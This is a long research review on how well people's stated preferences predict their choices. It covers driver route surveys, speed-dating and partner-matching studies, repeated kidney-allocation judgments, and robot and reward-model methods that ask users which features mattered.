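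In *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, Hess and Hensher (2010) studied 205 drivers in Sydney. Each driver chose 16 times between their current route and two hypothetical ones, which differed in five features. Afterwards the drivers said which features they had ignored throughout.

Researchers had commonly accepted such statements and set the weight of an ignored feature to zero. Hess and Hensher instead estimated one average weight for the drivers who said they had ignored a feature and another for everyone else. If the statements were true, the first weight should have been zero. The third column of the table gives the first weight as a percentage of the second.

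| Feature | Drivers who said they ignored it | Their average weight, relative to other drivers' | How many of them also seemed to ignore it when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in free-flowing traffic | 26 | 95% | 6 |
| Time in slow traffic | 32 | 59% | 0 |
| Running costs | 59 | 49% | 7 |
| Toll | 18 | 37% | 1 |
| Variability of travel time | 61 | 94% | 19 |

All five weights were clearly different from zero. Drivers who said they ignored slow traffic, running costs or tolls did care less about that feature than other drivers did. For the remaining two features, whether drivers said they ignored the feature was almost unrelated to how much they cared about it.

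The last column comes from a second analysis, in which Hess and Hensher estimated each driver's weights from the 16 choices. They classed a feature as ignored if its weight was too uncertain to tell apart from zero, using a cut-off that they admit was rather arbitrary. Drivers had said 196 times that they ignored a feature, but their choices supported only 33 of those statements. In another 79 cases, the choices suggested that a driver had ignored a feature without saying so.

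These individual classifications are less reliable than the group averages. Sixteen choices are too few to estimate five weights precisely, so the model partly bases each driver's estimates on the group average. Someone who ignored slow traffic could therefore get an estimate well above zero. The averages avoid this problem, but they don't show how drivers differ. A figure of 37 percent for tolls could mean that all 18 drivers cared a little, or that most didn't care and a few cared a lot.

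Other researchers use a latent class model to infer whether respondents ignored a feature. The model assumes that respondents fall into hidden groups and gives some groups a weight of zero on that feature. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues trace this use of the method to a 2007 paper by Hess and Rose. Hess and Hensher point out that the zero-weight group can also include people who care slightly about the feature. Still, ignoring features seems to be common. The blog Healthcare Economist cites a 2011 study by Hole, which accounted for the fact that ignoring isn't random and found that a substantial share of respondents ignored at least one feature.

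"Don't care" answers look less reliable in the Sydney result than in the study of British family doctors, who were fairly reliable in reporting what they ignored. Different statistical methods may explain part of the gap. The doctors' study used significance tests for each doctor, which can miss small weights, while Hess and Hensher pooled everyone who gave the same answer.

People can also mean different things by "ignored". Some of the drivers may have considered the toll only when it was high, or may have cared about it less than about other features. *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* reports a survey that asked people why they had ignored a feature. Some had ignored it because it made no difference to them, so a weight of zero is correct for them and will probably stay correct in the next set of choices. A zero weight would be wrong for someone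 who skipped the running costs because they hardly differed between the routes, or because making 16 choices was tiring.

If a user says "I don't care about tolls," an AI would therefore do better to give tolls less weight than to ignore them. It could also ask whether the user would care if the toll doubled.

### Speed-dating

Dating is a less artificial test, because people meet each other instead of reading a table of features. Eastwick and Finkel (2007), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, recruited 163 students for speed-dating and first asked them how much they valued physical attractiveness, earning prospects and other traits in an ideal partner. Over the month after the event, the researchers used 17 measures to track the students' romantic interest in people they had met there and people they met elsewhere.

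As in earlier surveys, men said they valued looks more than women did, and women said they valued earning prospects more than men did. But these differences disappeared when the students met real people. An individual student's answers also didn't predict what attracted that student at the event. Eastwick and Finkel suggest that the students relied on shared theories about attraction, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. They add that people describe their ideal partner when they are calm, and may want something else when they are excited. They also cite a 2005 study by Iyengar and colleagues, in which speed-daters' stated preferences correlated at only 0.00 to 0.17 with their decisions about whom to see again.

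Whether people have met makes a difference, though. UT Austin's *Review of research calls into question sex differences in face-to-face mate preferences* (2013) summarises a later meta-analysis that Eastwick led. Men put more weight on looks than women did when judging people they had never met, for example from online profiles, but not after talking face to face. So a stated preference might predict whom someone will click on but not whom they will like in person, much as people's choices between descriptions of songs did little to predict which songs they enjoyed.

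Li, Yong and colleagues disagreed that stated preferences fail at this stage. In *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages*, they had participants meet some people who were low on a trait and some who were average, and found that stated preferences for status and for looks did predict attraction. If nobody at an ordinary student event has very low status, a preference about status can have little effect on whom people choose there.

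Zhao, Sidari and colleagues (2024), in *Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy*, used a much larger sample of 1,145 Australian students who went on three-minute dates. For four of nine traits (kindness, intelligence, confidence and creativity), students who rated the trait as more important also responded to it more strongly. The effects were tiny. Raising a student's importance rating by one standard deviation raised the trait's effect on attraction by at most 0.05. The students also rated importance after the dates, which may have influenced their ratings.

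But the effect can be tiny even when people know what they want. Zhao and colleagues simulated daters who followed their stated preferences perfectly. The effect was 0.21 when attraction depended on two traits, but only 0.023 when it depended on 25, which is smaller than the largest effect in the real data. With that many traits, each one contributes so little to attraction that a difference in its weight barely shows. As the researchers added noise to the simulation with nine traits, their chance of detecting the effect fell from 100 percent to 57 percent and then to 10 percent. A study of 163 students could therefore easily miss a real link.

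### How to score a match

If single traits have effects too small to detect, researchers can instead compare a person's whole list of ideals with a partner's whole list of traits. Psychologists disagree about how to do this because the methods give very different results. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) applied four methods to the same data from 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner. They then rated their current partner, or the person they most wanted to date if they were single, on the same traits and said how they felt about that person.

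| Method | What it tests | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ideals and traits | Do people who want a trait more have partners with more of it? | 0.33 |
| Raw profile match | Do people like partners whose 35 traits resemble their 35 ideals? | 0.37 |
| Corrected profile match | The same, after subtracting what the average person wants and has | 0.19 |
| One trait at a time | Does a trait raise liking more for people who want it more? | 0.04 |

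The first method doesn't measure liking, and people may convince themselves that a partner has the traits they wanted. Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson (2019) had already argued that the strongest tests measure a person's ideals, the partner's traits and an outcome such as satisfaction.

The raw profile match also partly reflects ideals that most people share. Almost everyone wants a partner who is loyal and not careless. If a woman thinks well of her boyfriend, she will rate him as loyal and careful, so his profile will resemble a stranger's ideals as well as her own. When Eastwick and colleagues replaced each person's ideals with the average ideals of the whole sample, the effect was still 0.37.

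The corrected match removes this overlap. It tests, for example, whether someone who wants humour more than most people is happier with a partner who is funnier than most. When the researchers used both the average person's ideals and this corrected match to predict liking, the average ideals had an effect of 0.34 and the corrected match 0.11. A matchmaking system that looked for kind, loyal and attractive people, without asking users what they wanted, would capture most of what the 35 questions can predict.

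Questions were more useful for traits on which tastes differ. In the trait-by-trait analysis, the effect was 0.13 for being religious and 0.09 for being reserved, but close to zero for being considerate or supportive, which nearly everyone wants. An AI likewise gains little from hearing that someone wants a reliable builder, because nearly everyone does.

As a group, participants knew roughly what they valued. The ranking of the 35 traits by stated desirability had a correlation of about 0.85 with the ranking by how strongly each trait predicted liking. But "a good lover" ranked 12th in stated desirability and first in predicting liking, and "smells good" rose from 15th to fourth. "A good listener" fell from fifth to 14th. Women's answers also ranked good looks about 13 places too low on average, and men's about six.

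People might adjust their ideals to fit the partner they already have. To check for this, Eastwick and colleagues asked a separate group of Americans about their ideals and surveyed them again about three and a half months later. Among the 189 who had been single and then found a partner, the corrected match had an effect of 0.24, the same as for people who had been with their partner all along. The new relationships can't have shaped the ideals these people stated, because they stated them before the relationships began. Among those who stayed single, however, the effect on how they felt about the person they most wanted to date was 0.01. In the worldwide sample, where single people answered everything in one sitting, it was 0.19. Eastwick and colleagues don't know why the two results differ, but they raise the possibility that people see a desired partner in light of their ideals only when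 they have just been thinking about those ideals.

Zhao and colleagues are more sceptical of whole-profile scores. In their speed-dating data, all four scores that combined several traits seemed to show that people liked partners who matched their ideals. They then shuffled which preference was paired with which trait, so that a student's preference for intelligence might be compared with a date's looks. They concluded from this and other checks that the apparent matches were statistical artefacts. Their data covered nine traits and three-minute dates, so the result doesn't refute the worldwide study, but it does make a positive score weak evidence until someone has tried the same shuffle.

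Results for longer relationships are also mixed. In *Probing the predictive validity of ideal partner preferences for future partner traits*, Driebe et al. (2023) followed up 178 people 13 years after they had described their ideal partners and collected ratings of 322 relationships. People were more committed to partners who matched their earlier ideals, whichever match score the researchers used. But the corrected score was not clearly linked to relationship quality.

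These studies suggest that people know something about what they want in a partner, but an individual's answers add only a little to what a stranger could assume. The figure of 0.19 is probably too high, because participants rated their partners themselves. Eastwick and colleagues expect the effect to shrink if partners describe their own traits.

### When a true answer predicts badly

The laboratory studies of homes test only how accurately people report what they care about, while studies that predict real choices also test whether the list of features is complete. The list can be the bigger source of error. Eastwick and colleagues estimate that the corrected match on 35 traits explains perhaps 2 to 4 percent of the attraction specific to a particular pair of people. Most of the rest must come from something the questionnaire didn't cover.

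A true answer can even look false when the data leave out a feature. Suppose every flat near the flat-hunter's office would save her 20 minutes, which she values at 200 euros a month, but is on a loud road, and she values quiet at 250 euros a month. If the rents are equal, she will always choose the quiet flat further out. A system with no data on noise would infer that she likes long commutes and was wrong to say otherwise.

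She can also choose only from what is available. If every flat she can afford is about half an hour from work, commute time won't affect her choice, however much she cares about it. Landlords, like employers and dates, can also turn her down, so where she lives partly depends on who accepted her. Her choices between flats she could have had are better evidence, but a researcher who knows only her address can't see the alternatives.

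Finally, her circumstances may change between the answer and the choice. She would pay 10 euros a month for each minute off a commute that she makes five days a week. If her employer then lets her work from home on three of those days, each minute is worth only about 4 euros a month to her. Her first answer was right when she gave it, but an AI that kept using it would steer her towards expensive flats in the centre.

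## Studies that put the same moral choices to people again

The flat-hunter had a good reason to change her answer when she began working from home. But people also change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. A system that asks only once can't detect these changes, so it has to treat the answer as fixed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that feedback from a single moment may not reflect what users think after they have acted on an AI's output.

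Repeating a question also tests the choices that most of the earlier studies used as their standard. If someone chooses differently when she sees the same two options again, her choices don't give a single standard either.

Some of the most detailed evidence is about people's judgments of who should get a donated kidney. Researchers have proposed building the public's moral judgments into the AI systems that help match kidneys to patients, so unstable judgments could affect who gets a transplant.

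### Six pairs of patients, up to ten times each

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. A table gave eight features of each patient: child dependents, years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, the chance of rejecting the kidney, working hours afterwards, obesity, past violent crimes, and alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. There were five sessions, about two days apart, each with 60 comparisons and lasting about 22 minutes. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five.

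Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, so anyone who finished had judged each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions to make the pairs harder to recognise.

In two of the six pairs, one feature favoured one patient and the remaining seven favoured the other. For example, one patient would gain 15 years of life instead of 10, but the other had two children instead of none, had waited seven years instead of one, and was better on the other five features. In two more pairs, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

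On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were more consistent on the two lopsided pairs than on the four with more trade-offs. A smaller, earlier study by the same research group (Boerstler and colleagues, 2024) found rates of about 10 to 18 percent for controversial pairs.

These rates understate how often two of a person's answers to the same choice differ. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten departs from her usual answer 20 percent of the time, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of her answers, or 36 percent, differ.

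People changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals, when they seemed to use many features, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes aren't just random noise. However, the usual model of choice predicts more changes in close cases even if a person's weights never change. In the earlier example of two flats, cutting the better flat's lead from 0.2 to 0.05 would lower its chance of being chosen from 88 to 62 percent. The apparent number of features is also ambiguous, because a person who answers carelessly will end up with small, haphazard weights on all eight features and so seem to use them all.

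### Weights that drift

The researchers call these changed answers response instability. They also looked for model instability, a change in the weights behind the answers. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, had the models predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how much the predictions agreed beyond chance. For example, if two models agree on 90 percent of comparisons and would agree on 50 percent by chance, the score is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

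Agreement was lower between sessions further apart in time, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some of the disagreement must come from estimating eight weights from 60 answers, just as inconsistent choices made people's weights for homes look unstable from one day to the next. But that error should be about as large after two days as after eight, so the decline in agreement over time is better evidence of real change than the disagreement itself.

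Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median on each kind of stability. The two tended to go together. 147 people were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both, while 49 had stable answers but an unstable model and 55 had a stable model but unstable answers.

People with stable answers tended to rely more and more on their most important feature over the sessions. The researchers tracked this with entropy, which is 0 if one feature has all the importance and about 2.1 if all eight share it equally. People with unstable answers but stable models kept using many features. People whose answers and models were both unstable seemed to use the most features, and kept changing how much each one mattered. The researchers report a strong correlation (0.74) between the session number and this last group's total change in feature importance, but that total sums all the changes so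 far, so it could only grow.

Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained small neural networks on 80 percent of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. With one of the two types of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both counts than for people who were stable on both. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on everybody's choices together. Its gap was 5 points, but it predicted choices less well than the individual networks for every group.

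Part of this loss is unavoidable. If a person departs from her usual answer a fifth of the time, a model that correctly predicts all her usual answers will still be wrong a fifth of the time. But for the people who were unstable on both counts, networks trained on a single session made more errors the later the session they had to predict, which random slips alone shouldn't cause. This trend was clear for three of the four sessions used for training.

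### What people said they had used

The participants who completed all five sessions also reported how they had decided. They rated each feature's influence, ranked the eight features, and could describe their strategy in their own words. Keswani and colleagues compared all three kinds of report with each feature's importance in the fitted models.

The mismatch between people's ratings and their choices was largest among those with the most stable answers, who had based their choices on very few features but reported that more were relevant. The difference between the groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The groups didn't differ significantly in how well their rankings or written strategies matched their choices.

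This fits the older finding that people overstate minor features, but the rating scale probably exaggerated the effect. Ratings ran from −3 to 3, and the researchers converted their absolute values into shares. If someone rated her main feature 3 and two minor ones 1 each, the main feature would get a share of 60 percent, even if its true share was 80 percent. She could not report a larger share without claiming to ignore one of the minor features.

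The smaller mismatch among people with unstable answers doesn't show that they knew themselves better. A person who answered at random and gave every feature the same rating could get a close match, because the importance fitted to her answers would also be spread across the features. Rankings avoid the problem with the scale because they record only the order. But these tests compare the groups with each other, so they don't show how accurate the rankings were.

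### Twenty people explain their choices

Fitted weights don't show how a person reached a decision. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. Participants said which features should count, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained why.

Half of the people interviewed used cut-offs or otherwise didn't count every unit of a feature equally. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others thought time on the waiting list became important only after about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. Several ignored small differences in features they considered relevant. When a decision was hard, eight people decided by one feature alone, while four gave each patient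 points. Many said that assigning weights best described what they did, but they could only say which features weighed more, not by how much.

People who use rules like these may have no single answer to "Does waiting time matter to you?", because a gap of two years might not affect their choice even if a gap of six would decide it. One participant gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second because the patients in the third pair were more alike in other ways. An AI could mistake the effect of a different comparison for a change in the participant's values.

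Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that first apply a learned rule to each feature and then combine the results. These models predicted kidney choices at least as well as earlier models did. That supports the idea that people simplify, though accurate predictions don't prove that people followed those particular rules.

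While giving their reasons, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then started using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This looks like a considered change, but having to explain a preference can also distort it, as in the jam and poster experiments.

Other participants wanted facts the descriptions left out. Two said dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Someone who imagined toddlers one day and teenagers another could give opposite answers while applying the same rule.

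### Noise, a simpler rule or a change of mind

A changed answer can be a slip, the result of a simpler decision rule, or a considered change of mind. Counting the changes doesn't show which it was. Suppose one participant chooses patient A both times in each of the first three sessions, then patient B both times in each of the last two. Another chooses A twice in the first session and then one of each in every later session. Both get the same score for response stability because they chose A six times and B four times, even though the first seems to have switched once and the second can't decide.

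The timing of conflicting answers can help distinguish errors from changes in preference. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preference may change between blocks of questions but not within one. Conflicting answers within a block must then come from error. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being an error, two answers in the same block will disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of the time. Answers from different blocks will disagree equally often if the preference never changes. If it has a 20 percent chance of switching between two blocks, the rate rises to 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 82, or about 31 percent.

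The kidney study has the right data for this test because each repeated pair appeared twice per session, but its measure of response stability pools all the answers. Keswani and colleagues have made the data public, so other researchers could separate the answers.

Preferences can change between blocks. In earlier experiments on risky choices, Birnbaum and Bahra found that some people reversed their answers to all 20 problems from one block to another. If answers were independent random draws from unchanging preferences, any one person would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of doing this.

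But people's preferences can change without deliberation. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, describe a model in which preferences drift at random over time and people also make errors when answering. To find out whether people had changed their minds for a reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and repeated them about a week later. On average, 14 percent of answers moved from one side of the scale to the other, and 54 percent of participants switched sides at least once.

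After another week, 241 of them answered again. People who had switched sides on a dilemma had about five times the odds of switching again, though a change made for a reason should usually last. Scores on tests of reflective and open-minded thinking hardly predicted who would switch. Sixteen percent of participants said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas, and those who actually had switched accounted for only about 19 percent of the first round of switches.

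Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that most of the changes weren't made for reasons. They acknowledge, citing Nisbett and Wilson, that the self-reports are weak evidence. The test of whether changes last is stronger, but it could miss a minority of lasting changes if many other people waver. This study and the kidney study each covered only a week or two. Considered changes may be more common over longer periods, such as the two years before researchers again recruited participants in PRISM, a project that collects people's feedback on language models.

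It is harder to tell why people simplify. Keswani and colleagues suggest that those who used fewer features over time may have been tired or may have worked out what they cared about. The missing features should return at the start of a fresh session if people were tired, but not if they had reached a settled view. Someone who has decided that a criminal record shouldn't count should also stop holding it against patients in every pair, not only in the one that made her think about it.

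### Which answer to follow

One participant chose A in three sessions and then B in two, and who should get the kidney depends on why her answers changed. If they varied only through noise, an AI should go with the majority and choose A, although noise is unlikely because she answered consistently within every session. If she changed her mind after thinking about it, the AI should choose B and discard the older answers. If she was too tired to consider every feature in the last two sessions, the AI should choose A, because her earlier answers are a better guide to what she wants.

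Computer scientists have methods that give recent choices more weight and others that make a model less sensitive to noise. Favouring recent choices discounts useful data if the changes are noise, while averaging over all choices keeps counting views that the person has abandoned. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show why a person's choices changed, so the AI also needs to ask for reasons.

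They also suggest that some people with unstable answers may not have formed a preference yet, in which case the AI could keep presenting cases until they do. Presenting more cases may partly create the preferences the AI is trying to measure. According to the research that *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews, making choices changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences are already weak or uncertain.

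An AI could instead show her answers A and B together, without saying which is more recent, and ask which one she stands by. It should let her say that she can't decide. It shouldn't present B as her choice and ask her to justify it, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended faces they had turned down.

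## Robots and reward models that ask which feature mattered

An AI that asks people for their reasons needs a way to turn the answers into weights. Many of the methods for this come from robotics. A robot that learns from people typically has a reward function, a formula that scores every way of doing a task, and it carries out the one with the highest score. Researchers call a reward function learned from people's answers a reward model. Companies also use reward models to train chatbots.

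Robots asked people about features before anyone used the answers to learn a reward function. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz distinguished three kinds of question that a robot could ask while learning a skill: whether a movement was right, whether the person would give a demonstration, and whether a feature mattered, as in "Should I keep this orientation at the start?" According to *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), 82 percent of the questions that human learners asked were about features, and people thought the robot was smartest when it asked about them.

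Such questions test what a teacher knows about a task, which is easier to check than what she wants. Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz, in *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, had 30 people help a robot tell groceries apart. When the robot had few examples to learn from, the features people picked worked better than those a statistical method picked. But in a follow-up, people chose useful features only when the features meant something to them. The angle of a robot's joint, for example, usually doesn't.

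### From an answer to a weight

Basu and colleagues extended the idea from skills to preferences in 2018. Their simulated car scores a trajectory, meaning one stretch of driving, with a weighted sum of seven features, including its speed, its distance from other cars and how well it keeps to the middle of the lane:

R(A) = Σ θᵢ Φᵢ(A)

Here Φᵢ(A) is the total amount of feature i in trajectory A, and θᵢ is the feature's weight. The software shows a person two trajectories and asks which she prefers. It interprets her choice with the same formula that researchers use for choices between homes, with R(A) and R(B) as the total values. It then asks which feature was most responsible for her preference. The probability that she names feature f is

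P(f) = e^(β θ_f |ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ e^(β θᵢ |ΔΦᵢ|)

where |ΔΦ_f| is the size of the difference between the two trajectories on that feature. As before, β measures consistency, and each kind of answer has its own β. If it is 0, she names features at random. If it is very large, she always names the one with the largest product of weight and difference. (The formula assumes positive weights. When Basu and colleagues fitted β to real answers, they used the absolute size of the whole product, so that a feature the person dislikes could also be the reason.)

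The software keeps a list of candidate sets of weights, each with a probability. After every answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with those weights would give that answer, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose a passenger gives a weight of 0.6 to keeping away from other cars and 0.3 to staying in the right-hand lane. Two trajectories differ by 1 unit on the first feature and 3 units on the second, so multiplying each weight by its difference gives 0.6 and 0.9. With β at 2.5, as in the researchers' simulations, she names the lane with probability e^2.25 / (e^2.25 + e^1.5), or about 68 percent, even though it has only half the weight.

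If she takes the question to be about what matters to her in general, she will say "keeping away from other cars". That is true, but it shifts the software's estimate toward the wrong weights. Under the software's model, a person with her real weights would give this answer 32 percent of the time, and a person with weights of 0.8 and 0.1 would give it 78 percent of the time. One such answer therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong weights against the right ones by 2.4, and five of them, about pairs with the same differences, multiply the odds by more than 80. Her choices between trajectories would correct the estimate, but only gradually.

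Basu and colleagues' wording refers to "these two trajectories", which should help. But people who rate importance barely adjust for a feature's range even when they know it, and they may pay just as little attention to how much two trajectories differ on it.

### Ten students and a simulated car

Basu and colleagues tested the method on 10 students who had been driving for at least a year. Each student answered 20 questions that asked only for a comparison and 20 that also asked which feature was responsible. The software learned one reward function from each set. In 10 new traffic situations, the students then saw the best trajectory according to each reward function and chose between them. In 74 percent of cases, they chose the trajectory based on the questions that also asked about the responsible feature.

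These were the students' own preferences, and their new choices are a good test for an AI that has to act on what it learned. But the result doesn't show how much the answers about features contributed. A richer question collects two answers instead of one, so that method had more information. The software also chose different pairs of trajectories for each method. For questions about features, it favoured pairs that differed on only a few features, which are easier to compare.

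An earlier pilot study suggests that this mattered. The β for comparisons was 1.6 when the software asked only for comparisons and 5.65 when it also asked about features. If one trajectory is better by 0.3, a person with a β of 1.6 will choose it 62 percent of the time, and a person with a β of 5.65 will choose it 84 percent of the time. Some of the improvement in the main study may therefore have come from clearer comparisons. The students felt that answering questions about features made them better at comparing, rating this statement 6.3 out of 7 on average. Showing the same easy pairs with and without the extra question would separate the two explanations.

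The pilot also contains the most direct evidence about the answers. The researchers first estimated the weights of a few users, then measured how well their answers about features fitted those weights. The β for these answers was 3.8, compared with 0 for someone answering at random. In the example of the two lanes, a person with a β of 3.8 would name the right feature 76 percent of the time. So the answers contained information, but the sample was too small to show how much is typical.

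Some people can't say which feature was responsible. Basu and colleagues simulated users who skipped the question when all the features contributed about equally. After 40 questions, the software gave the true weights a probability of 0.012 if the simulated users had to answer every time and 0.016 if they could skip. Both figures are low because many other candidates were close to the truth. But when the software also allowed for skipping when choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003, and the method did about as badly as comparisons alone. The researchers suspect that selecting questions only by how many candidates the answers would rule out worked poorly with this more realistic model of the user.

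It therefore makes sense to let people answer "I don't know" to a feature question. But real users may give that answer for other reasons, such as not understanding what the feature is, and the software should not treat those answers as evidence that the features contributed equally.

### When silence counts as an answer

People rarely list everything that affected a choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the features they leave out. In the task, people choose between mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. They may also be asked to compare the mushrooms one feature at a time ("Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?") and to describe which features were important.

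The software learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit people's answers:

loss = (1 − λ) × L_whole + λ × L_feature

L_whole adds up the errors in predicting choices between whole mushrooms. If the model gave a choice a probability of 90 percent, the choice adds 0.11 to the loss, and if the model gave it 10 percent, it adds 2.3. L_feature does the same for every answer about a single feature, using the probability

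P(aⱼ over bⱼ) = e^(Rⱼ(a)) / (e^(Rⱼ(a)) + e^(Rⱼ(b)))

where Rⱼ is the score for feature j alone. The number λ sets how much the answers about single features count, and 0.5 worked best.

This last formula doesn't include the feature's weight, so these direction questions can teach the model that someone likes small mushrooms, but not how much size matters to them compared with smell. The model has to learn that from choices between whole mushrooms and from people's descriptions of what was important.

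Peng and colleagues treat any feature that a description doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. The software can then swap the two mushrooms' values on that feature and assume the person would make the same choice. If someone mentions two of the six features and the mushrooms differ on all six, the other four can be swapped in 15 ways, each of which adds a comparison.

This works if the person is indifferent to everything she leaves out. The flat-hunter might choose a flat that is 20 minutes closer to work, costs 150 euros a month less and has a new kitchen. These advantages are worth 200, 150 and 100 euros a month to her, so she truthfully explains that she chose it for the commute. The software would swap the rents, then the kitchens, then both, and each time record that she still prefers the closer flat. The last record would be wrong, because she would be giving up advantages worth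 250 euros to gain one worth 200. And since people fail to think of many objectives they later recognise as their own, they may leave out something that matters more than what they mention.

Peng and colleagues considered a bolder version that treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant in general. They chose instead to swap only the values in the pair the person had seen, which limits the effect of this error but doesn't prevent it. They also acknowledge that some preferences may not break down into features at all. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about the bounciness, colour or size of balls.

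In a test of the method, 36 people answered 30 questions each, with 12 people for each type of question. The reward model became more accurate with fewer examples when people also answered questions about features and described what was important, especially if only a few features mattered. People who compared whole mushrooms and single features, but gave no descriptions, took longer and felt more frustrated than people who only compared whole mushrooms. Those who also gave descriptions didn't report this extra frustration, which is surprising because they had more to do, and may be due to chance in such small groups.

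But the researchers gave participants reward functions and trained them to calculate each mushroom's tastiness. Participants who said that colour mattered were describing a formula rather than their own taste, so they couldn't be wrong about themselves in the way that the shoppers choosing stockings may have been. The experiment shows that people can communicate a known preference by answering questions about features, but it doesn't test whether they know which features produce their own preferences.

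The same goes for a second task, in which people had described which flights a given reward function favoured, and GPT-4 identified the features each description mentioned. One description includes the phrase "more stops good, but long length of stops bad", although few real travellers want more stops.

### Asking what doesn't matter

A robot can ask the user whether a feature matters instead of inferring that it doesn't. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a household robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when the mug is made of glass. The user first demonstrates what the robot should have done. The software then finds the smallest change to the scene that would have led the robot to act that way and shows her the result, such as the robot fetching a ceramic mug from the same place. It then asks her whether the material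 should matter.

If she says no, the software makes copies of her demonstration with mugs of other materials and trains the robot on all of them. So a wrong "no" does more harm here than in a survey, because the robot learns to ignore something she cares about.

In the experiment, 20 people gave 240 responses to tasks in three simulated environments. Seeing a successful alternative made them much better at identifying what had caused a failure. In a pilot study without this help, none of five people picked out the relevant features more often than chance. The pilot result mostly concerns people's understanding of the robot, because a person can know which features of an outcome she cares about without knowing why a robot drove into a table.

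The researchers also assigned the goals at random, so for the same scene one person might be told to want the robot to go to any object and another to want it to go to the blue one. When the proposed change conflicted with the assigned goal, people rejected it 79 percent of the time. They failed to reject it the other 21 percent of the time, even though the researchers had told them what to want. A person who knows what matters can therefore still answer a relevance question wrongly, perhaps because she misunderstands the question or loses track of the goal. Such errors would add to any mistakes she makes about her own preferences.

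### Features that the teaching missed

Both of these methods start from a choice or a failure that the person has already seen, but some features never come up that way. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up software to buy her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the weights on price and stopovers until the software picks the best flight from a list, a nonstop one for $7. The software never wrongly picked an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalise them, and it buys one from the next list.

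Their method searches for what her settings leave uncertain. It can present her with a choice between two reward functions, one that would select an overnight flight for $6 and one that would select a daytime flight for $8. She would buy neither flight from the original list, but choosing the second function shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

A feature query in this system asks her to set the weights of one or a few features while the software holds the others at stated values. This avoids the problem with the two keys, where nobody could usefully answer a question about one key without knowing what had happened to the other. She can move a slider and see which flight the software would pick. Mindermann and colleagues tied each question to visible outcomes because they doubted that people could state true weights in the abstract.

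In their simulations, questions about the weight of a single feature were already effective. The software could even use simple questions to learn reward functions in which many pairs of features interacted, as long as it allowed for interactions. When it wrongly assumed there were none, it became nearly certain of its conclusions and still chose badly. However, a formula generated all of "Alice's" answers, and the researchers say they would need studies with real users to find out how accurately people answer.

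A more recent project looks for missed features in demonstrations. Imagine someone guiding a robot arm as it carries a mug of coffee across a table ten times. The mug always stays upright, but its distance from a laptop varies a lot. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the mug upright to think about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the difficulty in a formula for the probability of a demonstration D:

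P(D) ∝ e^(Σ βᵢ θᵢ Φᵢ(D))

Each feature now has its own βᵢ, which measures how much attention the person paid to it. The formula multiplies attention by weight, so a feature she watched carefully but gave no weight has the same effect as one that matters a great deal to her but that she ignored. No number of similar demonstrations can distinguish these two cases.

The software therefore looks for features that vary about as much as they would if nobody were controlling them, and the robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on those. Before that, GPT-5.2 judges whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and the software drops the unnecessary ones, such as the distance to a fork. Having a language model decide which features are relevant for the user saves her time, but if she has an unusual reason to care about the fork, the robot will never ask about it.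 Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first name the uncertain features and ask whether they matter.

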